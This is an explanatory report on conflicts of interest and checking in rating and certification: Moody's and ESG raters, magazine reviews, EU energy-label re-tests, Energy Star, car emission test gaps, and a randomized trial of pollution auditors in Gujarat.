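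### Companies that share an owner with the rater

The listing also gave Moody's two large, long-term shareholders. Between 2001 and 2010, Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's investment company, owned an average of 16.4% of Moody's, and the fund manager Davis Selected Advisors owned 6.9%. *Does it matter who owns Moody's?* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2015) examined 9,550 new bonds, 927 of them from companies that were important holdings of one of these shareholders. Relative to S&P's ratings, Moody's ratings were 0.47 notches higher for these 927 bonds than for the others, after adjusting for the company's size, finances and industry. When both agencies made the same downgrade to one of these companies, Moody's was 71 days slower than S&P. The timing of upgrades did not differ.

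Bond buyers seem to have trusted the higher ratings. Each additional notch from Moody's was associated with a yield 26 basis points lower, whether or not the company shared an owner with Moody's. For an average bond of $325 million, the extra 0.47 notches would save the issuer about $400,000 a year.

Moody's showed no such generosity to companies held by its other large shareholders, none of whom kept a stake of 5% for three years. This makes it less likely that large investors just choose companies that Moody's likes. Kedia and colleagues also found no favouritism towards Berkshire's and Davis's holdings before Moody's was listed. But Moody's became more generous to companies in general after the listing, so this before-and-after comparison is harder to interpret than the comparison with other companies' bonds in the same years.

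Kedia and colleagues considered whether Moody's knew more about these companies through their common owners. Its higher ratings were not associated with a lower expected risk of default, calculated from share prices and debts. If its rating changes had contained better information, they should also have moved the price of insurance against default more than usual, but they didn't. A later preprint, *Unveiling Rating Bias through Synthetic Controls*, estimated how the ratings of Berkshire's companies would have developed without the ownership tie, and also found lasting inflation. It uses a different method but studies the same shareholder and the same listing, so it isn't a second case.

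Moody's denied the charge, telling the Financial Times that any overlap in ownership had "absolutely no bearing" on its ratings. At least one case supports the denial. *Buffett & Berkshire* (McIntyre, 2009) reported that in April 2009 Moody's cut Berkshire's own rating two notches, from Aaa to Aa2. Berkshire was then Moody's largest shareholder. But Berkshire was already on credit watch elsewhere, and an unusually famous company is not a good guide to how Moody's treated others. An average bias of half a notch is also compatible with many accurate ratings and some harsh ones.

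Environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings of companies provide a test of ownership bias that doesn't depend on Moody's listing. Tang, Yan and Yao (2025), in *The Determinants of ESG Ratings*, studied the rater KLD and what they call its sister firms, companies in which one of KLD's major shareholders also had a large holding. Some companies became sister firms only because KLD's ownership changed. KLD then raised their ratings, while other raters left theirs unchanged. This is close to an ideal test of whether a stake biases ratings, because the rater's interest changed while the companies presumably stayed the same.

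Sister firms whose ratings started out high went on to perform worse on ESG measures, which suggests that KLD had not spotted hidden strengths. But part of the increase in sister firms' ratings seems to have come from the owners passing on favourable information of little importance, so their pressure may not explain all of it. Tang and colleagues warn that they studied only one rater over a short period.

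Ownership can also give a rater new clients to please. Investors pay for most ESG ratings, but in 2019 two credit rating agencies paid mainly by issuers bought ESG raters. Moody's acquired a majority of Vigeo Eiris, and S&P bought the ESG ratings arm of RobecoSAM. Li, Lou and Zhang (2024), in *Do Commercial Ties Influence ESG Ratings?*, found that the two raters then became more generous to companies that already paid the new parent for credit ratings. The increase was 17% of a standard deviation, which would lift a company from the middle of the ranking to about the 57th percentile if ratings follow a bell curve.

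The ESG ratings became worse at predicting later ESG news, whereas they should have improved if the parent agencies had passed on useful private information about their clients. Favouring clients also seems to have benefited Moody's and S&P, since higher ESG ratings helped them keep those clients' credit rating business.

### Advertisers in wine and finance magazines

Advertising ties are easier to study than ownership ties because anyone can count the advertisements. Reuter (2009), in *Does Advertising Bias Product Reviews?*, compared the scores of two American wine publications. Wine Spectator sells advertising, while Wine Advocate did not. Wine Spectator gave advertisers and non-advertisers similar scores on average. But when Reuter used Wine Advocate's scores to adjust for quality, Wine Spectator's scores were almost one point higher for advertisers' wines on the 100-point scale.

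Reuter also found that Wine Spectator was no more likely to give its awards to advertisers than to other wineries, and found only weak evidence that it retasted advertisers' wines to give them another chance at a good score. The one-point gap could also arise without bias, because critics have different tastes and a winery would sensibly advertise in the magazine whose critics like its style.

Reuter and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Do Ads Influence Editors?*, studied mutual fund recommendations in three personal finance magazines (Money, Kiplinger's Personal Finance and SmartMoney) and two newspapers (The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal). The magazines were more likely to recommend a company's funds if it had recently advertised with them, after adjusting for the funds' features, the company's total advertising spending and earlier mentions. Adjusting for total spending matters because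 companies that advertise widely may be better known to journalists. The study found no such link at the two newspapers.

The magazines' bias seems to have cost readers little. Recommendations brought money into a fund but did not predict its returns, and the funds the magazines would probably have chosen without bias did about equally well. Comparing returns can't reveal favouritism if unbiased recommendations would have been no better than chance. The fund companies that advertised still gained customers at the expense of rivals that had not.

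### Client size, ease of checking and staff separation

The cases differ in country, decade and product, so comparing them is less reliable than the comparisons within each study. The size of the client still seems to matter. Moody's gave the largest boost, 0.73 notches, to the tenth of companies in which its two long-term shareholders had the largest stakes. It also favoured Berkshire's holdings more than those of Davis, which owned less of Moody's. Fund companies supplied a larger share of advertising at the finance magazines than at the two newspapers, which may be why the newspapers could ignore them, though differences in newsroom culture could also explain this. Size can also reduce bias, because many people watch a large company and would notice a late downgrade. This may help explain the earlier finding that agencies were less often late with large issuers.

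Bias is probably easier to sustain where readers can't check the grade. Li and colleagues point out that a bond eventually defaults or is repaid, but no comparable event settles whether a company deserved its ESG rating. They found less inflation for companies that published clear ESG information of their own, which made a flattering grade easier to challenge. Even experts can struggle to check these ratings. Four academics recently argued that an internal committee at MSCI, a large ESG rater, overrides rating changes that its model produces, partly to spare investors the cost of adjusting their portfolios. MSCI (2026) rejected the claim, saying the academics could not accurately reconstruct its scores. If that is right, an ordinary reader has little hope of checking them.

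Disclosing a rater's ties to the companies it rates is less useful than making the ratings easy to check. The Indian agencies had to publish what their clients paid them, and paying clients still got higher ratings, although the bias may have been larger before the rule. The agencies' websites showed only current disclosures, so Baghai and Becker had to get older ones from the agencies themselves or from the Internet Archive, which few investors would do before buying a bond.

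Raters often answer concerns about their other income by saying they separate the staff who grade from the staff who sell. CRISIL had such a policy in writing, and the Indian agencies sold consulting through separate subsidiaries, yet their consulting clients still received higher grades. Analysts can know who the important clients are without being told by the sales staff. Moody's analysts, for example, could find Berkshire's and Davis's main holdings in public filings. Buffett testified that he did not know how Moody's assigned its ratings, which could be true even if analysts favoured his companies.

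S&P, and later Moody's, offered to tell companies in advance how a merger or other deal would affect their rating, and the analysts who gave this advice also assigned the ratings. In 2001 Fitch's chief executive, Robin Monro-Davies, said Fitch had decided against such a service because once you promise a company a AAA, "it becomes more difficult to change your mind afterwards." Fitch began offering a comparable service the following year.

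Separation also fails if the managers above both groups care mostly about revenue. Mark Froeba, a former Moody's employee, testified that analysts who went along with clients' wishes got promotions and larger bonuses, and that banks could ask for a "flexible" analyst. Moody's chief executive, Raymond McDaniel, said he had seen no particular change in culture after the listing. Blind tasting is a stronger safeguard than separating staff, because a taster who doesn't know which winery made the wine can't favour an advertiser. It works only if any second tasting is also blind and the people choosing which scores to print don't know the wineries either.

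None of these studies compares the same rater with and without such a separation. CRISIL's policy may have had no effect, or it may have reduced a bias of a full notch to a third of a notch. Measuring its effect would require randomly assigning some analysts to work without knowing who the agency's other clients were.

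## Laboratory re-tests of self-declared energy labels

A laboratory can measure how much electricity a refrigerator uses, but not what a company's ESG rating should have been. Energy labels therefore allow a direct *back-check* of a self-declaration, in which someone other than the manufacturer repeats the test.

### From a measurement to an energy class

For each product group, EU law sets a test method and the limits of the energy classes, which run from A (best) to G on newer labels. The manufacturer tests the product, declares the results and registers the model in the EPREL database before selling it. National authorities can view technical documents in a closed part of the database and may re-test the product. According to the European Commission's *Report on the Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2017/1369* (2026), the system relies mainly on self-declaration, though boilers need third-party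 certification. In a 2024 survey cited in the report, 75% of people said the label directly influenced their choice of home appliances, so manufacturers stand to gain financially from a better class.

The rules for household refrigerators show how a measurement becomes a class. A laboratory measures daily electricity use in a room at 16°C and again at 32°C, averages the two figures and multiplies by 365. An index then compares the result with a reference consumption for an appliance of the same type and size:

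index = 100 × annual consumption ÷ reference consumption

An index of 41 or less earns an A. The upper limits are 51 for B, 64 for C, 80 for D, 100 for E and 125 for F, and anything higher is a G. If the reference is 250 kWh, a refrigerator that uses 160 kWh has an index of 64 and earns a C, but at 161 kWh it would earn a D.

An authority re-testing a refrigerator first tests one unit and accepts a consumption up to 10% above the declared figure, because units and laboratories differ slightly. If the unit exceeds that limit, the authority can test three more, whose average must meet the same limit. A refrigerator declared at 160 kWh passes with a measured consumption of up to 176 kWh, which corresponds to an efficiency index of 70.4 and a D rating.

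Manufacturers are not allowed to use this tolerance to improve their declared figures, but one that did would be hard to catch. Suppose test results vary around the true value with a standard deviation of 3% of the declared figure. A refrigerator that uses 168 kWh, 5% more than declared, belongs in class D but would fail the first test only about one time in 20.

### The EEPLIANT3 re-tests

In an EU-funded project called EEPLIANT3, 24 national authorities checked six product groups between 2019 and 2024. Inspectors first examined each model's paperwork, such as its label, technical documents and declaration of conformity. They then sent some of the suspicious models to accredited laboratories. The counts in the table come from PROSAFE's *EEPLIANT3 Publishable Report* (2024).

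| Product group | Paperwork checked | Paperwork faulty | Tested in a laboratory | Failed the first test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air conditioners and fans | 113 | 109 | 47 | 12 (26%) |
| Tumble dryers | 104 | 101 | 30 | 12 (40%) |
| Water heaters and storage tanks | 96 | 88 | 26 | 14 (54%) |
| Home ventilation units | 143 | 61 | 30 | 17 (57%) |
| Light sources | 199 | 187 | 80 | 62 (78%) |
| Local space heaters | 135 | 104 | 52 | 26 (50%) |
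| All six groups | 790 | 650 | 265 | 143 (54%) |

The space heater results come from the report's text, but its chart shows 29 failures among 49 models. PROSAFE, a European product safety forum, coordinated the project and now coordinates its successor, so it has some interest in showing that such checks find faults.

Faulty paperwork, such as illegible labels, broken QR codes and missing test reports, was poor evidence of a false efficiency claim. Nearly all the tumble dryers had at least one of these faults, yet all 30 tested in a laboratory met the energy efficiency requirements. Twelve of the 30 failed on other measures, such as how damp they left the laundry. The failure rate for all 265 models is 43% instead of 54% in the Commission's report, which counts only energy performance problems beyond the tolerance.

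A failed first test only raises suspicion, and the authority must test more units to confirm a fault. Authorities tested three more units of each of 20 models that had failed, and confirmed the fault in 13. Only one of the six air conditioners failed again, compared with 12 of the 14 other models. PROSAFE calls the variation among the air conditioners "puzzling".

Part of the uncertainty arises because EU law sets no tolerance for an air conditioner's cooling capacity, so each authority had to use its own judgement. By contrast, under a US rule for packaged terminal air conditioners, reproduced by FindLaw, the declared capacity is valid only if the average measurement is within 5% of it.

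Light sources did worst. Sixty-two failed on performance, and nine more either had no declared value to test against or declared values outside the legal limits. PROSAFE estimates that energy performance faults in the six groups would have wasted more than 15 terawatt-hours by 2033, and that enforcement on lighting alone could save 14.4 terawatt-hours.

None of these failure rates applies to the market as a whole, because the inspectors chose products they suspected were mislabelled. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models have false labels. Inspectors suspect 60 of these and 60 of the 900 accurately labelled models, and send all 120 to the laboratory. Half of the models tested fail, although only 10% of the market has false labels.

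Estimating the market-wide rate of false claims from that 50% requires knowing how well the inspectors' suspicions identified them. If 300 of 1,000 models made false claims and the inspectors tested 60 of those and 60 of the 700 honest ones, half the tested models would again fail. A random sample avoids this problem, which is one reason some experiments on auditors use random back-checks.

### Missing labels and weak enforcement

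Official reports often use "non-compliance" for both missing labels and false ones that inflate a product's grade, so their figures are easy to confuse. Dalli and Lotito, in *Revision of EU energy product legislation*, a European Parliament briefing from June 2026, cite an auditors' report that 57% of products sold online had a faulty label or none. The Commission's report also gives a figure of 57%, but for the share of in-depth inspections since 2017 that found a product non-compliant. Its 97% figure for faults in online shops matches the share of shops with faults in EEPLIANT3 (438 out of 450) and is not a rate of false claims.

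EEPLIANT3 built a program that searches online shops for missing labels, but confirming a false performance claim takes a laboratory test, which typically costs €1,000 to €10,000 per model. German authorities inspected 73,000 products in 2024 and Irish authorities 24,000, but most of these inspections were document checks in shops and online. EU countries had recorded only 3,147 in-depth inspections by the end of 2025, some based on documents alone, while EPREL contains about two million models.

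Penalties are often small too. The largest fine in EEPLIANT3's work on air conditioners and fans was €8,000, though the 13 product withdrawals in that group may well have cost sellers more. For a seller without a valuable brand, both the chance of exposure and the loss from it are low in the earlier inequality.

Dalli and Lotito cite the 2024 Draghi report on EU competitiveness, which blamed weak enforcement on the authorities' limited resources and poor coordination. In 2025 the Commission opened proceedings against Portugal and Romania, which had reported no in-depth checks for 2023.

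The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), published the same day as its report, would require the EU representatives of foreign manufacturers to cooperate with authorities. Tyre suppliers would have to file test reports that support the values on their labels. The proposal would also drop the default requirement for a printed label with every unit. Its key measures do not include independent testing before sale, so most labels would still depend on self-declaration.

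### Energy Star before and after third-party certification

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) created Energy Star in 1992 as a voluntary label for efficient products. Products either qualify or don't, with no classes like those on the EU label. For years, manufacturers of most products reported their own figures. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, tested this arrangement undercover and published the results in *Energy Star Program* (2010).

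The investigators set up four companies consisting of websites, rented mailboxes and mobile phones, and submitted 20 invented products. Energy Star approved 15, rejected two and had not decided on the other three when the investigation ended. One approved product was a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator. EPA officials said probably nobody had read its description because the energy figures were plausible. Another was an air cleaner whose picture showed a space heater with a feather duster and fly strips stuck to it. When investigators claimed that a dehumidifier was 20% more efficient than any on the list, Energy Star asked whether the figure was right and accepted their emailed confirmation.

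Only four of the 20 products needed independent verification. Energy Star rejected a ventilating fan and a light bulb because they lacked it. The air cleaner was supposed to meet an Underwriters Laboratories safety standard, but Energy Star approved it without checking with the laboratory. The fourth, a string of lights with results from an invented laboratory, was still awaiting a decision. Requiring outside tests was therefore of little use unless officials confirmed that the tests had taken place.

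GAO's operation showed that a dishonest company could easily get the label, but it did not measure how many real manufacturers had lied. It also did not examine the checks on products already on sale. Competitors also test real manufacturers' products. After rivals complained about some LG refrigerators, the Department of Energy reached an agreement with LG in 2008 on how to test them, and later ordered LG to remove the label from some models. A rival has a stake in finding fault, but it may also pay for tests that a regulator can't afford.

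Since 2011, Energy Star has required an EPA-recognised third party to certify a product's test data before the manufacturer can use the label. Energy Star lists more than 20 such certification bodies and 500 laboratories. Manufacturers can still test in their own laboratories if someone witnesses or supervises the tests, according to Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *Third-party verification required for Energy Star products*.

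Certification bodies also re-test products already on the market. EPA's *ENERGY STAR Labeled Products* (2024) reports that these bodies tested 1,218 models in 2023, with a compliance rate of 94%. Lamps, light fittings and decorative lights made up only 132 of the models tested, but 45 of the 74 that the agency disqualified that year. Some of the disqualified models had failed in an earlier year, so the two counts don't give an exact failure rate. But lighting did much worse than other products, as it did in Europe.

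The 94% compliance rate doesn't show that American labels are more accurate than European ones, because EEPLIANT3 deliberately tested suspicious products. Under Energy Star's rules, EPA can nominate up to half of the models for re-testing, and certification bodies must choose the rest at random. Separate results for the randomly chosen models would give a fairer estimate for the market, but EPA's summary combines the two groups. It is also unclear how much third-party certification improved accuracy, because the undercover test provides no failure rate for real products before 2011.

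The industry still does some of the checking itself. AHAM, the appliance manufacturers' association, administers re-tests of products such as clothes washers and dryers. AHRI, an association for heating and cooling equipment, presented its 97.2% compliance rate for 2012 as evidence of integrity, according to SNIPS NEWS's *AHRI program exceeds EPA compliance rate* (2013). That rate was four percentage points above the Energy Star average, but lenient checks would also produce a high rate.

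### Designing for the limit and for the test

A manufacturer can exploit the rules with a product that passes every re-test. In the refrigerator example, cutting consumption from 161 to 160 kWh raises the class from D to C, but a further cut to 130 kWh leaves it at C. The manufacturer therefore has a strong reason to reach 160 kWh but little reason to go lower. Shoppers would see the same C on a 160 kWh refrigerator as on a 130 kWh one, although the first uses nearly a quarter more electricity.

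*Bunching with the Stars* (Houde, 2018) found that manufacturers in the United States also offered products that clustered at the Energy Star requirement. The clustering isn't evidence of false figures, and the requirement may have led some manufacturers to improve their products. But it does mean that certified products often only just meet the requirement.

Even if every declaration is accurate, a class can stop distinguishing between products because too many of them reach it. The EU aims for at least ten years to pass before most models reach class A on a new or revised label. According to the Commission's report, 90% of registered washing machine models were in class A within six years.

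Manufacturers can also tune a product to the test. Under EU rules, laboratories test split air conditioners using compressor settings that the manufacturer specifies. This is legal, but the compressor runs without those settings in a home, and PROSAFE reports considerable differences between test results and real-life use. GAO says that Consumer Reports and the Department of Energy's inspector general have raised the more troubling possibility that manufacturers use computer controls to manipulate the results. Repeating the official test is unlikely to expose either practice, because the same settings or controls would operate again.

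### The gap between official and real-world car emissions

The best measurements of how far test results can drift from everyday use come from cars. Official figures for fuel use and carbon dioxide (CO₂) come from a laboratory test, and a petrol or diesel car emits CO₂ in proportion to the fuel it burns. *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) reports that new cars emitted 4% more CO₂ on the road than in the official EU test in 2001, and about 37% more in 2016. Drivers' habits probably didn't change enough to explain the increase, so carmakers seem to have got better at doing well in the test.

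The EU began to introduce a more realistic test in 2017. For 2018, the gap between official and on-road fuel use was about 8%, according to records that drivers entered on a German website. New cars have carried fuel meters since 2021. Readings from about 8 million cars show that the gap for combustion cars, including ordinary hybrids, was 18% for those registered in 2021 and 19% for those registered in 2023. The drivers' records show a smaller but also growing gap of 11% to 12% for the same years. Among new cars other than zero-emission ones, official emissions fell by 16% between 2018 and 2023, while estimated emissions on the road fell by 1%.

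The gap is far larger for plug-in hybrids, which can run on a battery or burn fuel. Their official figure depends on an assumption about how people drive. In simplified form, it is

official emissions = (1 − s) × e

where s is the assumed share of distance driven on electricity and e is the emissions per kilometre for the rest. If e is 160 grams and s is 85%, the official figure is 24 grams. If owners actually drive only 25% of the distance on electricity, the car emits 120 grams, five times as much. The carmaker could have measured everything correctly.

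Díaz and colleagues found that plug-in hybrids registered in 2023 emitted about five times their official figure, mainly because the test overestimates electric driving. T&E's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim* reports that cars registered in 2024 emitted an average of 145 grams per kilometre on the road, against 24 in the test. The official average was 15% lower than for cars registered in 2023, while the on-road average was 5% higher.

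T&E campaigns against plug-in hybrids, but its figures come from official data. According to the European Environment Agency, carmakers have collected readings from the fuel meters since 2021, and national governments have done so since 2023. Carmakers have no obvious reason to exaggerate a gap that embarrasses them.

newmobility.news' *ICCT PHEVs emit 5 times more CO2 in real world conditions* (2026) reports that the gap amounts to about 20 million tonnes of uncounted CO₂ a year. The underlying numbers are 840,000 new plug-in hybrids, 99 extra grams per kilometre and a lifetime of 240,000 kilometres. The total is therefore what one year's new cars would emit over their whole lives, not what all plug-in hybrids emit in a year.

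Some of the gap has causes other than gaming. The Dutch research organisation TNO (2025) found that electric cars were using more energy on the road while their official consumption fell slightly, and attributed most of the increase to heavier vehicles. For plug-in hybrids, the remedy is to correct the assumed share of electric driving. The EU scheduled corrections for 2025 and 2027, and T&E reports that carmakers have been lobbying to cancel the second. Like the food companies behind Smart Choices, they are trying to influence the standard itself.

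### Faults that a re-test can and cannot find

Prices are a poor guide to an energy label's accuracy. Houde found that the extra price of a certified refrigerator in the United States matched what the average consumer would pay for certification, but buyers who trust a false label would pay the same premium. Surveys are also a poor guide, because the 90% of Europeans who told the Commission's researchers that the label was easy to understand couldn't know whether its figures were right. Most owners see one electricity bill for the whole home, so they are unlikely to notice that a refrigerator uses 10% more than it should. A laboratory can measure the difference directly.

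A re-test normally follows the same method as the original test, so it repeats any fault in that method. A laboratory that perfectly repeated the official test on an average plug-in hybrid from 2024 would confirm the figure of 24 grams, although the car emits 145 on the road. The same problem arises when someone re-runs an AI developer's own tests. Fuel meters in cars exposed the error because they recorded fuel use after the sale, but most household appliances have no equivalent that reports to a regulator.

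## Experiments that changed how raters are chosen and paid

A re-test can show that a rater was wrong, but not whether choosing and paying raters differently would have prevented the error. Before-and-after comparisons can't easily show this either, because other factors may explain the change. S&P, for example, chose when to start charging issuers, and a new rule on brokers' capital came a year later. An experiment avoids both problems by selecting at random which rated parties get the new arrangement. The fullest experimental evidence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat.

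### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. An auditor visited each plant three times a year to measure its air and water pollution. The plant chose and paid the auditor, just as a bond issuer chooses and pays its rating agency under the issuer-pays model.

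Under the scheme's rules, the board could strike off an auditor who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers the results were unreliable. Plants that hired their own auditors paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, by far the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000. At those prices, many auditors cannot have been taking all the required measurements. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), the researchers' report to a funder, adds that many of the auditors with the best reputations had cut back or closed their auditing businesses because they could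 not produce accurate reports at a profit.

The researchers and the board ran the trial in 2009 and 2010 in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. Of 473 eligible plants, a random draw placed 233 under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the tests and leave a modest profit.
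- Engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They measured the same pollutants at the same points, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

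The other 240 plants went on choosing and paying their own auditors.

These rules change every term of the earlier inequality, in which a rater inflates a grade when f > qV. Random assignment and a flat fee remove the ordinary commercial part of f, the reward for a lenient report, and leave only bribes. Back-checks raise q, the chance of exposure. A fee well above the market price raises V, the future income an auditor could lose. Back-checking even 20% of visits makes habitual cheating risky. An auditor who falsified one visit's results would have an 80% chance of escaping a back-check, but one who falsified ten would have only an 11% chance of escaping all of them.

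### False reports of compliance

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made unannounced back-checks at a sample of the plants that chose their own auditors. These auditors did not know their work might be checked, and the results did not affect their pay.

The clearest example is suspended particulate matter, the fine dust and droplets in a boiler's smoke, for which the legal limit is 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors at these plants reported that 7% of readings were over the limit, while the back-checks found 59%. The auditors also reported 73% of readings as between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% in the back-checks.

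The auditors seem to have picked figures that would pass without looking suspiciously good. The clustering alone does not prove false reporting, just as it does not for refrigerators that only just qualify for Energy Star, because the plants could have been aiming just below the limit. But then the back-checks would have clustered there too, and they did not.

The same pattern appears across all eight air and water pollutants. The first two rows of this table are derived from Duflo and colleagues' estimates for all eight combined, and the third row covers only particulates.

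| Share of readings | Own auditor: reported | Own auditor: back-check | New rules: reported | New rules: back-check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within the legal limit | 85% | 56% | 67% | 62% |
| Between 75% and 100% of the limit | 37% | 10% | 18% | 9% |
| Particulates between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 19% | 39% | 14% |

Auditors overstated the share of legal readings by 29 percentage points under the old system and by about 5 points under the new rules, a fall of 81%. Some false reporting continued under the new rules, since auditors still recorded far more particulate readings just below the limit than the back-checks did.

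Auditors arranged their visits in advance and back-checkers did not, so a plant could have switched on its filters for the auditor and off again afterwards. Even an honest auditor would then have reported less pollution than the back-check found. This may explain part of the 29-point gap, but not why readings bunched just below the limit or how auditors could pay for the tests out of such low fees. It also cannot easily explain the difference between the two groups, because auditors announced their visits in both.

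Missing reports are another possible source of error. Each year, between 26% and 36% of the plants in each group did not submit an audit, and the dirtiest plants had the most reason not to. When Duflo and colleagues reweighted the data so that the plants that reported resembled the whole sample, the estimated fall in false reports shrank from 23 to 19 percentage points.

Nine auditing firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both systems at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal at a plant under the new rules than at a plant that had hired it. This comparison is close to an ideal test of the stake's effect, since the firm had the same skills and equipment at both plants. It also means that the new rules did not work merely by attracting more honest firms. In the smaller set of readings that had a matching back-check, the difference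 within firms was in the same direction but could be due to chance.

### Effects on pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. If the rules had made no difference, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in 30. Most of the improvement was in water. The most striking difference was in biochemical oxygen demand, a measure of how much oxygen waste water strips from a river, which averaged about 150 milligrams per litre instead of 300. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the researchers' own network, reports a 28% overall fall in air and water pollutants, but the effect on air pollution alone was too small to distinguish from zero.

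Under the new rules, the share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions and most of them stayed above the limit. These plants had the most reason to cut pollution because an accurate report put mainly the worst polluters at risk of severe penalties. The board threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was up to 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was over ten times the limit.

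The result is sensitive to extreme readings because so few plants account for it. Capping the highest 1% of readings cuts the estimated fall from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues argue against the cap because the plants with those readings also had records of violations and high readings for other pollutants.

The trial overlapped with a second experiment, in which the board inspected randomly chosen plants about three times a year instead of 1.4. Those plants received more than twice as many citations, but their pollution did not fall by a statistically significant amount. The estimated fall was about half as large as the one from better audits, but the two estimates are too imprecise to show that better audits reduce pollution more than extra inspections do.

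Better audits were fairly cheap. The researchers put the extra cost at about $400 a year per plant for the auditor's work and $180 for back-checks. They tentatively valued the fall in pollution at about $7,300 per plant, using the charges China and Colombia levy on the same pollutants.

### Which part of the package mattered

Every plant under the new rules got all the changes at once, so the trial cannot show how much each of random assignment, central payment and back-checks contributed. The sample was too small to test them separately. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors with a reputation for leniency would still attract clients, even with some back-checks. If a central fund paid more but nobody checked the work, auditors could pocket the extra money or pass it back to the plant. If an authority assigned auditors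 at the old price, the auditors could not afford to take the measurements.

The bonus began at the start of the second year, a year after the other changes. During the first year, the pollution that auditors reported at plants under the new rules gradually fell, probably because the plants were getting cleaner. When the bonus began, reported pollution at these plants jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. This is a large change, since auditors under the old system were understating pollution by about 0.30 standard deviations. A team that audited 15 plants, the maximum, would lose 262,500 rupees a year if it fell from the most accurate group to the least accurate. That is more than the price of ten audits on the open market.

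But the researchers did not randomize who could earn the bonus, and other things changed at the same time. They showed auditors how the formula would have scored their first-year readings, which may have served as a warning. They also drew a new allocation of auditors, and the number of firms working under the new rules rose from 18 to 27. The jump is good evidence that something at the start of the second year made auditors report more pollution, and the bonus is the most likely cause.

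Back-checks may also have had an effect of their own. Once the colleges began to visit plants under the old system, auditors who had recently had a reading checked there became more accurate. Duflo and colleagues treat this result as tentative. They more confidently rule out the idea that higher income alone made auditors honest, because audit firms that earned the higher fee at some plants kept filing false reports at others.

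### The reform after the trial

Gujarat adopted much of the package statewide in January 2015. According to 3ie, the non-profit that received the researchers' report, the revised scheme combined random allocation of auditors, a predetermined fee and rechecks by academic experts. Published descriptions of the scheme do not include the accuracy bonus. J-PAL reports that software assigns the auditors, so neither auditors nor officials can choose who audits a plant. Five years later, the board announced that it would continue to allot auditors randomly for 2020–21, according to Simpliance's *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders* (2020).

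It is less clear whether the accuracy lasted. No published study seems to have repeated the back-checks since the whole state adopted the scheme, and Duflo and colleagues had warned that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors. The nearest thing to a later check is *Other important issues*, a chapter of a 2022 report by India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General. It covers audits of 26 industrial units in 2017–18 and 2018–19. Only six of the audits calculated the total load of air pollution, and five of those got it wrong. The auditors' readings also did not match those from the board's inspections and from continuous monitors, and the public could not see the audit reports.

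The review suggests that assigning auditors at random does not ensure careful work if nobody follows up on the reports. The state had cut the board's authorised staff from 728 posts to 505 in 2018. But these faults do not show that the reform failed. The 26 units included power stations and refineries, which are much larger than the plants in the trial, and the chapter gives neither the size nor the direction of the mismatches. The state government replied that its legal limits apply to concentrations, not total loads.

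Other Indian authorities have copied parts of the scheme. The Odisha State Pollution Control Board (2017) decided to pick auditors at random from its own panel and pay them itself, using an annual fee collected from the plants. In exchange, plants in its "orange" category became exempt from routine inspections. Gujarat's audits were in addition to inspections, but in Odisha a false audit could be the only information the regulator gets about an exempt plant that year.

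National rules from India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) also require random assignment, and they bar auditors from having other business ties to the plants they audit. But the rules leave fees to later guidelines and do not appear to require back-checks. They let the owner of a project commission an audit, without explaining how that fits with random assignment. In Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025), Debadityo Sinha, who leads work on climate and ecosystems at Vidhi Legal, warns that the new agency in charge of auditors could yield to industry or government if it is not independent. The government gave that job to one of its own bodies in March 2026. According to the National Productivity Council's *About Environment Audit Designated Agency*, application forms for auditors were not yet available,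 so the national scheme has no results yet.

### Laboratory experiments on raters' judgement

In the laboratory, researchers can change one part of a rater's situation at a time, which was not possible in the Gujarat trial. Jollineau, Tanlu and Winn (2014), in *Evaluating Proposed Remedies for Credit Rating Agency Failures*, asked MBA students to play credit analysts. They varied who paid the rating agency and whether the students had to justify any departure from a quantitative model's result. Ratings were highest when the borrower paid and no justification was required. Changing the payer or requiring a justification lowered the ratings, but doing both lowered them no further.

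This suggests that an agency could get much of the benefit of a new payer from a cheaper rule about paperwork. The argument from Gujarat is almost the opposite, that each remedy needs the others. The difference may be due to the setting. A student in an experiment has no client who can leave for a more lenient analyst, so the study captures the pressure an analyst feels but not the market that rewards giving in to it. Lower ratings are also not necessarily more accurate, and the study couldn't check their accuracy against defaults because the companies were imaginary.

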